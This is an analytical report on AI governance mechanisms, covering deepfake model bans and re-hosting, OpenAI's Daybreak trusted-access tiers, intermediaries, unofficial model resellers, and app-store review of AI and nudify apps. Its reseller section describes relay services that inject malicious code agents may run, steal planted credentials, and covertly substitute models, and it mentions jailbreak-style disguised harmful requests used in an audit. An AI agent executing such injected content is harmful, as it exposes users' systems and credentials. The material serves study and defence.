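Payment companies make unreliable safety regulators because they act to protect themselves. The April rules covered fetish material that need not involve any real person, while models of real women stayed online for another month. Rules that prioritised the worst harms would probably have covered the models of real women first. A payment processor also loses its influence over a platform once it carries out its threat to withdraw. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) mentions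 that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency payments after a mainstream processor withdrew.

Civitai enforced the May ban on a large scale. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* said the new policy would remove all of the roughly 35,000 models studied by Hawkins and colleagues. 404 Media later reported, drawing on Wagner and Cetinic's research, that at least 50,000 models had been deleted.

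### The models that reappeared

Civitai gave uploaders a short notice period before removing their models. Some users were already organising on Discord, a chat service, after hearing that payment companies wanted changes. When Civitai announced the ban, they hurried to copy what they could. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

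The copies had names like "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The archivists had built a separate website that matched deleted models to their copies. 404 Media's reporter used that website and Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models to count the copies.

Hugging Face did not answer the reporter's questions. Hawkins and colleagues had quoted a Hugging Face ban on content published without the consent of the people represented, but 404 Media found nothing in the content policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people. The policy did prohibit sexual content made without consent, so moderators must again decide whether a model counts as sexual content when its page shows nothing sexual.

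Dividing the 5,000 copies by the 34,439 celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted gives 15%, but this ratio doesn't measure how much of the banned activity moved elsewhere. The two numbers come from different times. Users went on uploading celebrity models between December 2024 and the ban, and if Civitai deleted 50,000, the ratio falls to 10%. The 5,000 is also a minimum. It includes only copies that a reporter could trace on one hosting site, and leaves out those on other sites, in private chat groups and on the hard drives of people who had downloaded a model earlier.

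Even a complete count of copies would be a poor guide to how much people used the models. The 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3% of the models but had about 1.4 million of the 14.9 million downloads, nearly a tenth. Archivists in a hurry may well have saved the popular models first. If the copied 15% had previously attracted 60% of the downloads, the 15% figure would greatly understate how much of the useful stock survived.

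The ratio could also overstate how much activity remained. A model that anyone could find by searching for its name on Civitai became a file with a meaningless title on another site. Members of the right Discord channel could still get it, but a curious teenager might not. If most new users gave up, 5,000 surviving copies could support far less than 15% of the earlier activity.

Displacement, as defined at the start, concerns the forbidden activity, here making sexual images of people without their consent. To measure it, researchers would need to know how many such images people made before and after the ban, and with which tools. Hugging Face could provide part of the answer by comparing its download records for the copies with downloads of the originals on Civitai. Neither company seems to have published such a comparison.

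### Later measurements

*Monet* searched eight hosting sites, up to May 2026, for image models whose makers openly advertised uses that the sites prohibit. One site, an archive that lists models from elsewhere and publishes no content rules, had 8,318 harmful models. Of these, 997 (12%) were no longer on Civitai but were still available through the archive.

This 12% is a share of the models the archive holds, so it doesn't indicate what share of Civitai's deleted models survived. An archive that had saved every deleted model could still show 12% if it had also copied many that Civitai kept. The figure also covers harmful models in general, not just models of real people, which made up only 935 of the 23,947 models in the study across all eight sites.

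*Monet* reports that about 41% of the harmful models were copies that one hosting site had taken from another to enlarge its own collection. A model removed from one site can therefore remain on another without any user re-uploading it. Copying from Civitai to the archive also surged on 24 April 2025, the day after the April rules took effect and a month before the ban on depicting real people. Yet the number of new harmful models on Civitai hardly changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Developers seem to have kept uploading to Civitai, rather than moving elsewhere, while somebody made backups.

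Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a board on 4chan where people request and share sexual images of real people. Between late January and early March 2026, they collected links to 1,451 explicit models, nearly all of them on a single archive. The original host had deleted 63% of the models shared through that archive at least once, but people could still download them.

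This is strong evidence that determined users can get round a removal, but it doesn't mean that 63% of removals fail. Cui and colleagues counted only links that still worked, so models that had disappeared completely could not appear in their data. They also collected the links from a community that had good reason to look for surviving copies.

The best sign that the ban caused some inconvenience is a user's complaint in another part of 4chan. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *It Takes a Forum*, examined 282,154 posts from a long-running discussion there about making such images, dated June to November 2025. In July one user complained that, since Civitai's ban, people had to make new models privately, and that models of two particular women could not be found. The discussion's guides did link to adapters of 141 women, but many of those guides also disappeared later.

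Medeiros and colleagues also noticed a brief rise in mentions of models and other resources in July and August, which they call "possible displacement" from Civitai. Their data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so the rise can't be compared with the level before it and could be ordinary variation.

Inconvenience might matter because people who can't make the images themselves, and can't easily find a tool to do it, may often go without. By their automated count, only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one in reply. The software probably missed some replies, but the gap is very large.

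### Whether fewer people made deepfakes

The availability of models is only a step towards the harm. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied how two events in spring 2025 affected the volume of sexual deepfakes that people posted and requested. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes, a large website for deepfake pornography, shut down a week later after a service provider cut it off.

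They tracked three other websites from November 2024 to September 2025. For each one they built a synthetic control, an estimate of how much people would have posted in the deepfake section if the events had not happened. It is a weighted average of other pornographic sections on the same site, with the weights chosen so that the average followed the deepfake section closely before the events:

gap in week t = posts in deepfake section − (w₁ × posts in section 1 + w₂ × posts in section 2 + …)

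If the events had discouraged people from posting, there should have been fewer posts than expected afterwards. Instead, one site averaged 737 more posts a week than expected, and the 4chan board where people request images averaged 3,294 more. A third site had about 103 extra posts a week in its section for AI-generated images, but its sections for fakes and celebrities showed no clear change.

To check whether chance could explain the results, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the events had targeted it. On the first site, the deepfake section departed further from its estimate than any of the other 26 sections in the test, which gives a p-value of 1 in 27, or 0.037. The 4chan test ranked only ten sections, so its p-value could not have been lower than 0.1, however large the effect. The increases are fairly convincing, but their cause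 is less certain, because 4chan had been offline for much of late April and the rise on the first site began in March, before either event.

The study was not designed to test Civitai's ban, which came about four weeks after the House vote and well within the period the researchers tracked. Whatever its effect on the supply of models, the ban did not produce a visible drop in deepfakes on these sites, though posting might have risen even faster without it.

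The effect may have been weak partly because the technology was changing. According to Hawkins and colleagues, an adapter for a particular person takes as few as 20 photographs to train, which makes people with many pictures online easier to depict. Newer tools can often work from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues estimate that 55.8% of the sexual deepfakes in their collection showed people who were not celebrities. The share was higher for videos, which can be made by animating one picture. Their software for recognising celebrities was right 88% of the time in a small test, so the exact split is uncertain.

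Image models that are popular bases for celebrity adapters also produced a much larger share of the pictures of celebrities than of other people. SDXL, the most common base, produced 36.4% of the celebrity pictures and 18.2% of the others. A ban on adapters of named individuals therefore probably helps famous women most. It helps a classmate or colleague less, because the abuser may need only one photograph and either a general-purpose model or an image-undressing app.

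### What hosting sites could do together

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) argues that developers are responsible for creating harmful models, but that distribution platforms are mainly responsible for how accessible they are. The pattern of copying suggests that hosting sites could do more to limit access than they have. *Monet* traced many of the archive's files to Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded 3,820 of them into 942 repositories. About 80% of these repositories had an empty description or none at all. Hugging Face depends heavily on reports from users, who are unlikely to report a page with no description of its contents. Its staff could look for these accounts themselves, since a few hundred is a manageable number.

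*Monet* also recommends that sites share digital fingerprints of the models they remove. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so a site can use it to recognise an exact copy even if it has been renamed. Civitai already calculates one for every model it hosts. Matching copies to a list of deleted models is feasible, since one reporter did this for 404 Media's count with a spreadsheet and the archivists' own website.

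Fingerprints wouldn't stop a careful uploader for long. Any change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, and training a new adapter of the same person produces a file that no site has seen before. Sites would also have to agree on what to remove. *Monet* compared the rules of seven hosting sites and found that all seven restricted deepfakes of real people, but they differed on much else, including violence and sexualised poses. If sites automatically copied each other's removals, a questionable decision such as the one about the singing Xi Jinping would spread to all of them, and the uploader would have to appeal to each site separately.

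## Approval before access to a model

Civitai could delete a model's page, but not the copies that people had already downloaded. A provider that keeps its model on its own computers can decide who may use it, or who may use it with fewer restrictions, before they send any requests. More commonly, providers let almost anyone open an account and penalise those who misuse it.

Requiring approval can prevent harm that a later ban can't undo. But reviewers have to judge applicants largely by what they say about themselves and their plans, so they will turn away some honest people and admit some dishonest ones.

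### OpenAI's review of applications built on GPT-3

OpenAI opened GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to selected developers in June 2020. In those early years it reviewed the applications developers built on the model. A firm like Wrenfield would have had to submit its chatbot and get OpenAI's approval before launching it.

The reviewers judged each application by its intended use. According to the changelog for OpenAI's usage policies, the company's guidelines listed uses that it almost always approved and uses that it did not allow. In February 2021 the company clarified that developers could not build generators of tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed requirements for deciding individual cases. The changelog doesn't give a reason for the ban on post generators, but a tool that writes one post can just as easily write thousands for fake accounts. The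 ban also covered harmless uses, such as helping a bakery write captions. OpenAI's current policy instead forbids spam and deception in any product.

OpenAI ended the reviews in two steps. From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer, as long as they followed the rules. The company described this change as a move to an "outcomes-based approach" and did not elaborate. On 9 November, three weeks before it released ChatGPT, it also dropped registration and relied on monitoring.

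The change is understandable. Under the old system, staff had to review every submission, so their work grew with the number of developers, and a developer could alter an application the day after OpenAI approved it. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many applications it refused, so there is no way to tell how much misuse the reviews prevented.

### Vetting people instead of products

Approval has since returned for users who want a model's help with work that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Reviewers now look mainly at who the user is, much as cloud companies would under the know-your-customer proposals. Anthropic runs such programmes for security work and the life sciences, and OpenAI's *Safety checks* mentions a special access programme for the life sciences too. The best documented is OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity, Trusted Access for Cyber, which it also calls Daybreak.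 OpenAI divides it into levels:

| Level | Who can get it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | General models with their normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work such as analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, and a few individuals by exception | Fewer refusals on more models, and the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, for work such as authorised break-in tests |
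| Red with a further approval | Organisations that OpenAI approves for this model | GPT-6 Cyber |

OpenAI launched the most restricted model on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the scope researchers set. The company rates the model's cyber abilities "Critical", the highest level in its risk framework.

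The level of access makes a large practical difference. In an internal OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95% of advanced security requests and standard GPT-5.6 completed 1.5%, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model*. The specialist model may be more skilled, but a gap this large probably comes mostly from the standard model's refusals. A professional without approval therefore gets almost no help with such requests, and a criminal who took over an approved account would get a lot.

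### From application to revocation

A freelance security tester who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on a setting that replaces the account's password with at least two stronger ways to sign in. One of these must be a physical security key, a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy from it. The setting protects the account from theft but disables the usual recovery by email, so a tester who loses every key and recovery code may never get back in.

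The applicant then completes an identity check. Passing it does not guarantee approval, as OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Organisations apply separately and may have to describe their security work and name the accounts that will do it.

Approved testers still get the standard safeguards until they switch Daybreak on. They may use it only on systems that they own or have permission to test, and may not resell it or build it into a product for customers. Some safeguards always remain on. For the specialised models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated monitoring that can suspend access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitoring may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work, and customers can ask support staff to restore access before a seven-day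 period ends.

The tester can also lose approval without doing anything suspicious, for example by no longer having a suitable key. They would then have to fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI reports that it corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual users. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to readmit them.

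Applicants who fail the identity check can sometimes try again. If they remain ineligible, support staff can't overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it. People in some regions can't join. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many applicants it has admitted, refused or removed, so outsiders can't judge how strict the programme is.

### Routers, gateways and shared accounts

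Vetting a customer achieves little if that customer gives unvetted people access to the model. Intermediaries such as model routers and gateways connect their own customers to other companies' models. A router sends each request to one of many companies' models, and a gateway gives an organisation or the public a single connection to them. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required any service that lets third parties use its models directly to obtain its "prior review and approval". OpenAI says existing agreements still apply, so an intermediary whose contract already permits resale may be better placed than a newcomer.

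Approved services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, address concerns and coordinate enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, interprets coordinated enforcement to mean that a user banned from one service must not be able to continue on another, but notes that OpenAI has not explained in detail how this will work.

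An application that uses a model only to power its own features needs no approval, though it must still follow the other rules. A possible reason comes from Huxiu's summary of OpenAI's announcement, which describes two layers of protection. One is trained into the model, and the other consists of the systems and people around it, such as monitoring and investigations. A router's customer can write any instructions, so much of the second layer depends on the router. Wrenfield also stands between OpenAI and its own subscribers, but it adds instructions about its character to every message and limits what the product does. The exemption also means that OpenAI doesn't have to return to reviewing every application, as it did until 2022.

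The boundary will sometimes be unclear. If Wrenfield let subscribers replace the character's instructions with their own and connect their own software, its chatbot would work much like a gateway.

Intermediaries worry providers partly because they hide individual users. Suppose 5,000 people use a router that sends all their requests through one OpenAI account. If one of them asks for help with a weapon on Monday and again on Thursday, OpenAI can't tell that both requests came from the same person. It can block each request, or close the account and cut off the other 4,999 users too.

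OpenAI's partial solution is the safety identifier, a code that the intermediary or application attaches to each user's requests. Wrenfield would convert a subscriber's internal number into a code called a hash and send it with every message. OpenAI could then see that one subscriber had sent all the dangerous requests and block that person without learning a name. In its *Safety checks* guide, OpenAI recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. It also says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block could shut a subscriber out for good.

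Identifiers work only if the service sending them is honest and careful. A careless service could give a blocked user a new account and therefore a new code. Two routers that each hash their own internal numbers will also produce different codes for the same person, so the codes alone can't show that someone banned by one has moved to the other. Approval could help because OpenAI can check how a service assigns codes before granting it access.

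Some services will find it hard to fit the rule to their business. Huxiu cites b.ai, a router launched by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun in May 2026. It had more than two million users by July and advertises anonymous payment and sign-in through a blockchain. Huxiu expects b.ai either to change substantially or to stop offering OpenAI's models. By early December the rule had been in force for only two weeks, too short a time to know what b.ai or other services will do.

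### An audit of unofficial resale services

Some resellers operate without the provider's permission. They attract customers who find the official service too expensive, can't pay for it from their country or live where the provider doesn't sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's regional restrictions also cover companies based elsewhere if people in an unsupported region control or majority-own them.

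Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether such services supply the models they advertise. They started with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 whose published code called a commercial language model, including 21 that used at least one unofficial service. They then searched other code for those services' internet addresses and identified 17 services in all, which researchers had used in 187 papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Four of the services had closed by the time the paper was written.

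Zhang and colleagues then audited three popular services between September and December 2025, checking eight models on each. They compared the official and unofficial versions' answers to the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.8% of questions from a medical licensing exam through Google and about 37% through each of the three services.

This is the source of the paper's widely repeated "47.21%" performance gap, which is a difference in percentage points for one model on one test at the worst of the three services. Huxiu repeats it as though it applied to OpenAI's models, which lost much less on that test. Across the mathematics and science tests, the average loss ranged from 2.6 points at the best service to 9.8 at the worst.

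To check which model was really answering, Zhang and colleagues used fingerprinting. They sent each service a fixed set of questions and measured how closely the replies resembled those of known models. The advertised model was not the closest match in 11 of the 24 tests, or 45.83%. The mismatches were of several kinds:

| Closest match in the failed tests | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A small downloadable model from another company | 4 | GPT-5 resembled GLM-4 9B |
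| A version without step-by-step reasoning | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner resembled DeepSeek-Chat |
| A newer or larger model from the same company | 4 | GPT-5-mini resembled GPT-5 |
| An older version of the same model | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat resembled its March 2025 version |

Fingerprinting can make mistakes, especially between close relatives, so each mismatch is evidence of a switch rather than proof. But errors can't plausibly explain all 11 mismatches. In a trial where Zhang and colleagues knew which models were answering, the method wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The trial covered only three honest set-ups, though, so the error rate on real services could be higher.

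The three services passed the identity test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though it had the largest drop in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services were running the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that seemed to be answering in place of GPT-4o-mini at one service, scored 42.9% on a hard science test, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. A developer who checks only the model's identity, or only its score on one test, could easily miss a change.

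### What a developer can assume about safety

Zhang and colleagues also sent the services harmful requests in disguised forms and had another model score how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. With one kind of disguise, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the three services. With another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.01 through OpenAI and 0.05 through one service, both very low.

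The scoring counts only answers that are both harmful and valid, so a weaker model may get a low score because it misunderstands a disguised request and gives a useless answer. A lower score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a service is safer, and someone who sends the same request undisguised might get a different result.

Suppose Wrenfield uses the provider's official service to test how a model responds to subscribers who mention suicide, then launches through a cheaper reseller. The results may not apply to the chatbot its subscribers use, because the reseller might use another model, shorten the conversation to save money or alter Wrenfield's instructions. A quick trial might not reveal these changes. Wrenfield would have to repeat its safety tests through the reseller, and keep repeating them, because the reseller can change the model at any time.

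An unofficial service may also attack its users. Huxiu describes another study, *Your Agent Is Mine*, which tested 28 paid and 400 free relay services. Nine inserted malicious code into what they passed on, and 17 tried to steal login details that the researchers had planted as bait. The inserted code is particularly dangerous for AI agents, which may run it.

Developers can't rely on price to avoid bad services. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between what a service charged and how much accuracy it lost. With only 24 data points, they could easily have missed a moderate link, so their claim that this refutes the idea that more expensive services are more faithful is too strong. They recommend using the official service where possible, and otherwise checking an unofficial one before and during use and naming it when publishing results.

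The audit is good evidence that developers should know who is running their model, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's approval rule. Zhang and colleagues excluded routers that disclose where they send requests, such as OpenRouter, and these are the services most likely to apply for approval. Unofficial resellers were already breaking providers' terms, and an operator who hides their identity is unlikely to apply, so OpenAI will have to find and block those services itself. The rule could still help developers tell approved services from the rest if OpenAI publishes a list.

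### Whether approval is worth its costs

The case for approval is strongest where a single misuse could do serious and lasting damage. Closing a spammer's account after a week still limits the spam, but if an attacker has already broken into a hospital's network, closing their account doesn't undo the damage. Verifying identities also makes bans harder to evade, because a banned person can't return simply by using a new email address. OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that the company's checks won't prevent all misuse and presents them as an addition to other safeguards.

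Whether requiring approval helps or harms defenders depends on what OpenAI would do without it. If OpenAI would otherwise sell its most capable cyber models to everyone, the requirement denies a tool to every defender it turns down. If OpenAI would otherwise keep such a model to itself, the requirement gives some defenders a tool that none of them would have had. OpenAI makes the second comparison, which seems fairer for GPT-6 Cyber. That comparison is less convincing for routine work, such as analysing malware with a general model that OpenAI already sells to the public.

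Even fairly accurate checks can turn away many honest applicants. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 plan attacks and the rest are defenders. If the checks stop 90 of the attackers and wrongly refuse 5% of the defenders, they turn away 495 defenders, or 5.5 for each attacker stopped. If half of those 90 attackers find another model that serves them equally well, the checks turn away 11 defenders for each attack prevented. Such substitutes are easy to find for simple attacks because uncensored models can be downloaded. Substitutes are probably much scarcer for attacks that need the most capable models, which is an argument for reserving strict approval for those models.

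A defender who is refused access can still use the standard models for tasks such as reviewing code. But a volunteer in an excluded region who maintains widely used software may need more than that, and cannot appeal to anyone who can overturn the decision. As with bans, an outside reviewer could check a sample of refusals without telling applicants which signals counted against them.

Small firms face other obstacles. The programme's terms require a customer to cover third parties' claims against OpenAI if someone violates the terms using the customer's access, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. A bank can absorb that risk, but one reckless employee could bankrupt a four-person security company. Such a company must also join a separate partner programme to build Daybreak into a service for its clients.

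Subsidies may help some of them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to cheaper access, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. But subsidies don't remove the liability, and a small firm that protects ordinary shops may not qualify.

Approval also requires people to give up some privacy. Security researchers sometimes work under pseudonyms, for example when they study criminals or a government that might retaliate, and an identity check links their real name to the questions they ask the model. Even with Daybreak approval, customers need a separate agreement to stop OpenAI from keeping those questions. Safety identifiers reveal less, but a plain hash of an email address is weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. An outside body could verify researchers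 and give the provider only a code for each, though it would have to give a banned researcher the same code if they applied again.

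## Review in app stores and chatbot stores

App stores check a finished product shortly before it reaches the public, whereas trusted-access programmes vet the person who will use a model. By the time of the store's review, Wrenfield has chosen a model, written its character and spent most of its money, so a rejection can be very costly. The store's reviewers also see the app as subscribers will use it, which a model provider mostly can't.

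### From submission to removal

Wrenfield submits its app to Apple with a description, screenshots and answers to questions that determine its age rating. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* also require a demo account, a running server so the chatbot can reply, and notes on any feature that isn't obvious. Apple scans every app for malware and has a person review it. If the reviewer rejects the app, Wrenfield can ask questions, fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal. Apple also reviews updates, and Wrenfield has to describe each new feature specifically.

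Once an app is on sale, Apple may learn of problems from users' complaints or the press. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) describes a procedure Apple added that June for user-created content. Apple asks the developer to remove forbidden content and submit a plan to improve compliance. Depending on the response, it may take the app down until the developer shows improvement. For repeated or egregious violations, it can remove the app at once and expel the developer.

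This process suits a game better than a chatbot, because a chatbot has no fixed content to inspect. A reviewer might exchange 20 messages with Wrenfield's character, while subscribers will exchange millions. Wrenfield could also change its product after approval by editing the character's instructions on its own server, without sending Apple a new version. Developers could likewise change their GPT-3 applications after OpenAI's early reviews.

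### What the stores require of AI apps

Several of Apple's rules apply to a companion chatbot, though a reviewer can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Apple's rule | What Wrenfield has to do | What a short review can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Filter objectionable material, let users report it, respond in time and block abusive users | Whether anyone answers the reports |
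| Age rating | Answer the rating questions honestly, and restrict content that exceeds the rating by users' verified or declared age | What the chatbot says in a long conversation |
| Outside AI services | Disclose what personal data it shares with them and get explicit permission first | What the server passes on later |
| Hidden features | Describe every feature and make it available to the reviewer | Anything the developer switches on after approval |

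Google has similar rules. In early 2024 it began requiring apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. It also bans apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", even as a prank. Both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their apps. Google says an outside body, the International Age Rating Coalition, sets the ratings in its store.

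The rule on outside AI services affects Wrenfield directly, because its server sends every message to a model provider. Apple tightened its data-sharing rules in November 2025 (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*), and reviewers sometimes enforce them. In *iOS App Review*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains of repeated rejections despite several attempts to fix the app. Apple's reviewers replied that the app still did not explain what data it sent to an AI service, identify the recipient or ask permission. The rule evidently prompted the developer's changes, though one complaint can't show how often Apple enforces it.

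In the European Union and Japan, developers can also distribute iPhone apps through other companies' stores. Apple still checks those apps, but against a shorter list of rules. In the April 2026 guidelines, that list included the rules on hidden features, honest age ratings and outside AI services, but not the ban on pornographic material. Wrenfield could use another store to offer a more explicit character, if its model provider allowed one, but would still have to ask users before sending their messages to that provider.

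### Custom GPTs and the services behind them

OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024. It lists custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with added instructions, files or tools. Some have an "Action", which lets ChatGPT send data to an outside service. OpenAI banned GPTs intended for romantic companionship, which would have excluded Wrenfield's character, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found "AI girlfriends" on offer.

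Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2025), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*, examined what data the connected services collected. In May 2024 they gathered 119,274 custom GPTs, mostly through unofficial directories, and found 4,592 distinct Actions. Each Action comes with a written description of the data it asks for, so they used a language model to sort those descriptions into 145 types of data without running the services. In a manual check of about 2,000 descriptions, the model had chosen the right type about 92% of the time.

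A GPT called Healthy Chef sent a user's ingredients and dietary preferences to a recipe service, which needed them. An advertising service in the same GPT received the user's whole question, including details about their health. OpenAI did not isolate the services within a GPT from each other, so one service could obtain information that the user meant for another.

OpenAI prohibited the collection of passwords and similar credentials, but 9.1% of the GPTs with connected services collected some. Most of these asked for API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's account. Only 0.7% collected passwords. Since fewer than one in 20 GPTs had a connected service, about 40 GPTs in the whole collection were collecting passwords, which still put their users at risk.

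The study's best-known finding is that only 5.8% of the services clearly disclosed their data collection. Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare each service's privacy policy with the data it requested, then checked the results by hand for 625 items of data. The model caught almost every undisclosed item, but its accuracy (87.4%) and precision (86.6%) imply that it also wrongly flagged nearly half of the items that a policy did disclose. If such errors were independent, a service that disclosed all five items it collected would pass only about 4% of the time. The errors probably clustered in certain services, so the distortion may be smaller, but the true share is very likely above 5.8%.

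The privacy policies are stronger evidence of weak checking. OpenAI required every Action to have one, but many services shared identical policies. Among the policies appearing at least four times, 27% were empty and about a third belonged to outside services such as Google or GitHub. Some developers had linked to OpenAI's own policy. A reviewer who opened these links would have noticed the problem within seconds. OpenAI stated in its terms at the time that it might not review GPTs at all.

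Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested the behaviour of 782 custom GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work. They sent each GPT tailored requests, then used a language model to judge whether the replies broke OpenAI's usage policies. About 58.7% of the GPTs gave at least some sign of a violation. Violations seemed likely in these three categories, so the figure isn't an estimate for the whole store.

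Rodriguez and colleagues also found that most of the problems came from the underlying model rather than from what the GPTs' makers had added. Stricter store review can only fix the problems that developers introduce. If ordinary ChatGPT writes a student's essay on request, for example, removing a GPT called "Essay Writer" will make little difference.

### Directories of connectors and agent add-ons

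Newer directories list connectors, which let a chatbot read or change data in another service, such as a calendar. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside developers' apps in late 2025, its guidelines required apps to have a privacy policy, collect as little data as possible and keep their content suitable for teenagers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both required developers to label which of a connector's tools only read data and which can change or delete it. A chatbot can use the labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation, so a false label could let it delete files without asking. Reviewers can test whether a tool matches its label, but a connector usually runs on its developer's server, where the developer can alter it after approval.

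Some stores for agent add-ons began with hardly any checks, although a malicious add-on can be more dangerous than a bad custom GPT because the agent may run programs on the user's own computer. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons on ClawHub, a store for users of the open-source agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious. Koi linked 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, so the 12% mostly reflects one group's mass uploads, and the share could have been close to zero a month earlier. Still, the finding suggests that a store with little review can quickly accumulate many malicious entries.

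### Apps that undress people in photographs

Apple and Google have much more experience reviewing software, but both have repeatedly listed "nudify" apps, which make a clothed person in a photograph appear naked. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, investigated both stores three times in 2026. Its researchers uploaded AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist and asked each app to undress them or put their faces on naked bodies.

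The January results come from the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the April results from its *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* and the October results from its *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026).

| Investigation | How the researchers found apps | Apps that could undress people | What the stores did |
|---|---|---|---|
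| January | Searches such as "nudify", plus a list from the broadcaster CNBC | 47 at Apple, 55 at Google | Apple removed 27 or 28, Google 31 |
| April | Top ten results for seven search terms | 18 of 46 at Apple, 20 of 49 at Google | Apple removed 15, Google seven |
| October | Top 15 results for 14 search terms, using accounts for a 13-year-old boy | 135 across both stores | Google suspended apps and restricted searches; Apple changed its rules |

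The October investigation used twice as many search terms as April's and looked further down the results, so the numbers don't show that the problem grew during the year. By October the stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress" and "deepnude", but less obvious terms still led to nudify apps.

The October report estimates that the 135 apps had earned $3.9 billion. Apple and Google take up to 30% of the apps' revenue, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) mistakenly describes the full $3.9 billion as Apple and Google's revenue. Many of the apps are also general photo and video editors, and nobody knows how much of the money came from people using them to digitally undress others.

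Reviewers miss these apps partly because the apps have a general purpose. A tool that replaces any part of a picture can replace a jumper with bare skin, but a reviewer who tests it only on furniture won't see that. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand. They found that 109 (70%) could make nude images of people without their consent, and another 16 refused only some attempts. So many apps failed that many of their developers had probably not thought to block nudity. Bizo Mobile, the Polish maker of a dress-up app, said it had never intended such use, and released a fix for Android on the day it replied to the Tech Transparency Project.

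Other developers deceive the reviewers. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked like innocent tools and revealed a deepfake interface only after installation. Apple removed 19 of the network's apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Testing an app once before approval won't catch this, so reviewers would have to test it again later, ideally from an account that the developer couldn't distinguish from an ordinary customer's.

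The stores also made some of these apps easier to find. In April, Apple ran an advertisement for a nudify app as the first result in three of the searches, and both stores' autocomplete suggested search terms that led to more of them. The age ratings were often wrong. DreamFace, which made a topless video of a test figure in January, was rated for ages nine and up in Apple's store and 13 and up in Google's. In October, the teenage accounts could download dozens of nudify apps whether or not parental controls were on, because the controls rely on those ratings.

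Outside pressure preceded many of the removals. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Apple then removed several, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). In October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment, Apple explicitly banned apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule on hidden features. Apple had already banned "overtly sexual or pornographic material", so the new wording mostly makes an existing ban harder to dispute.

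Removal also leaves existing users unaffected. On the researchers' test phones, nudify apps kept working after the stores had taken them down.

### Products before and after review

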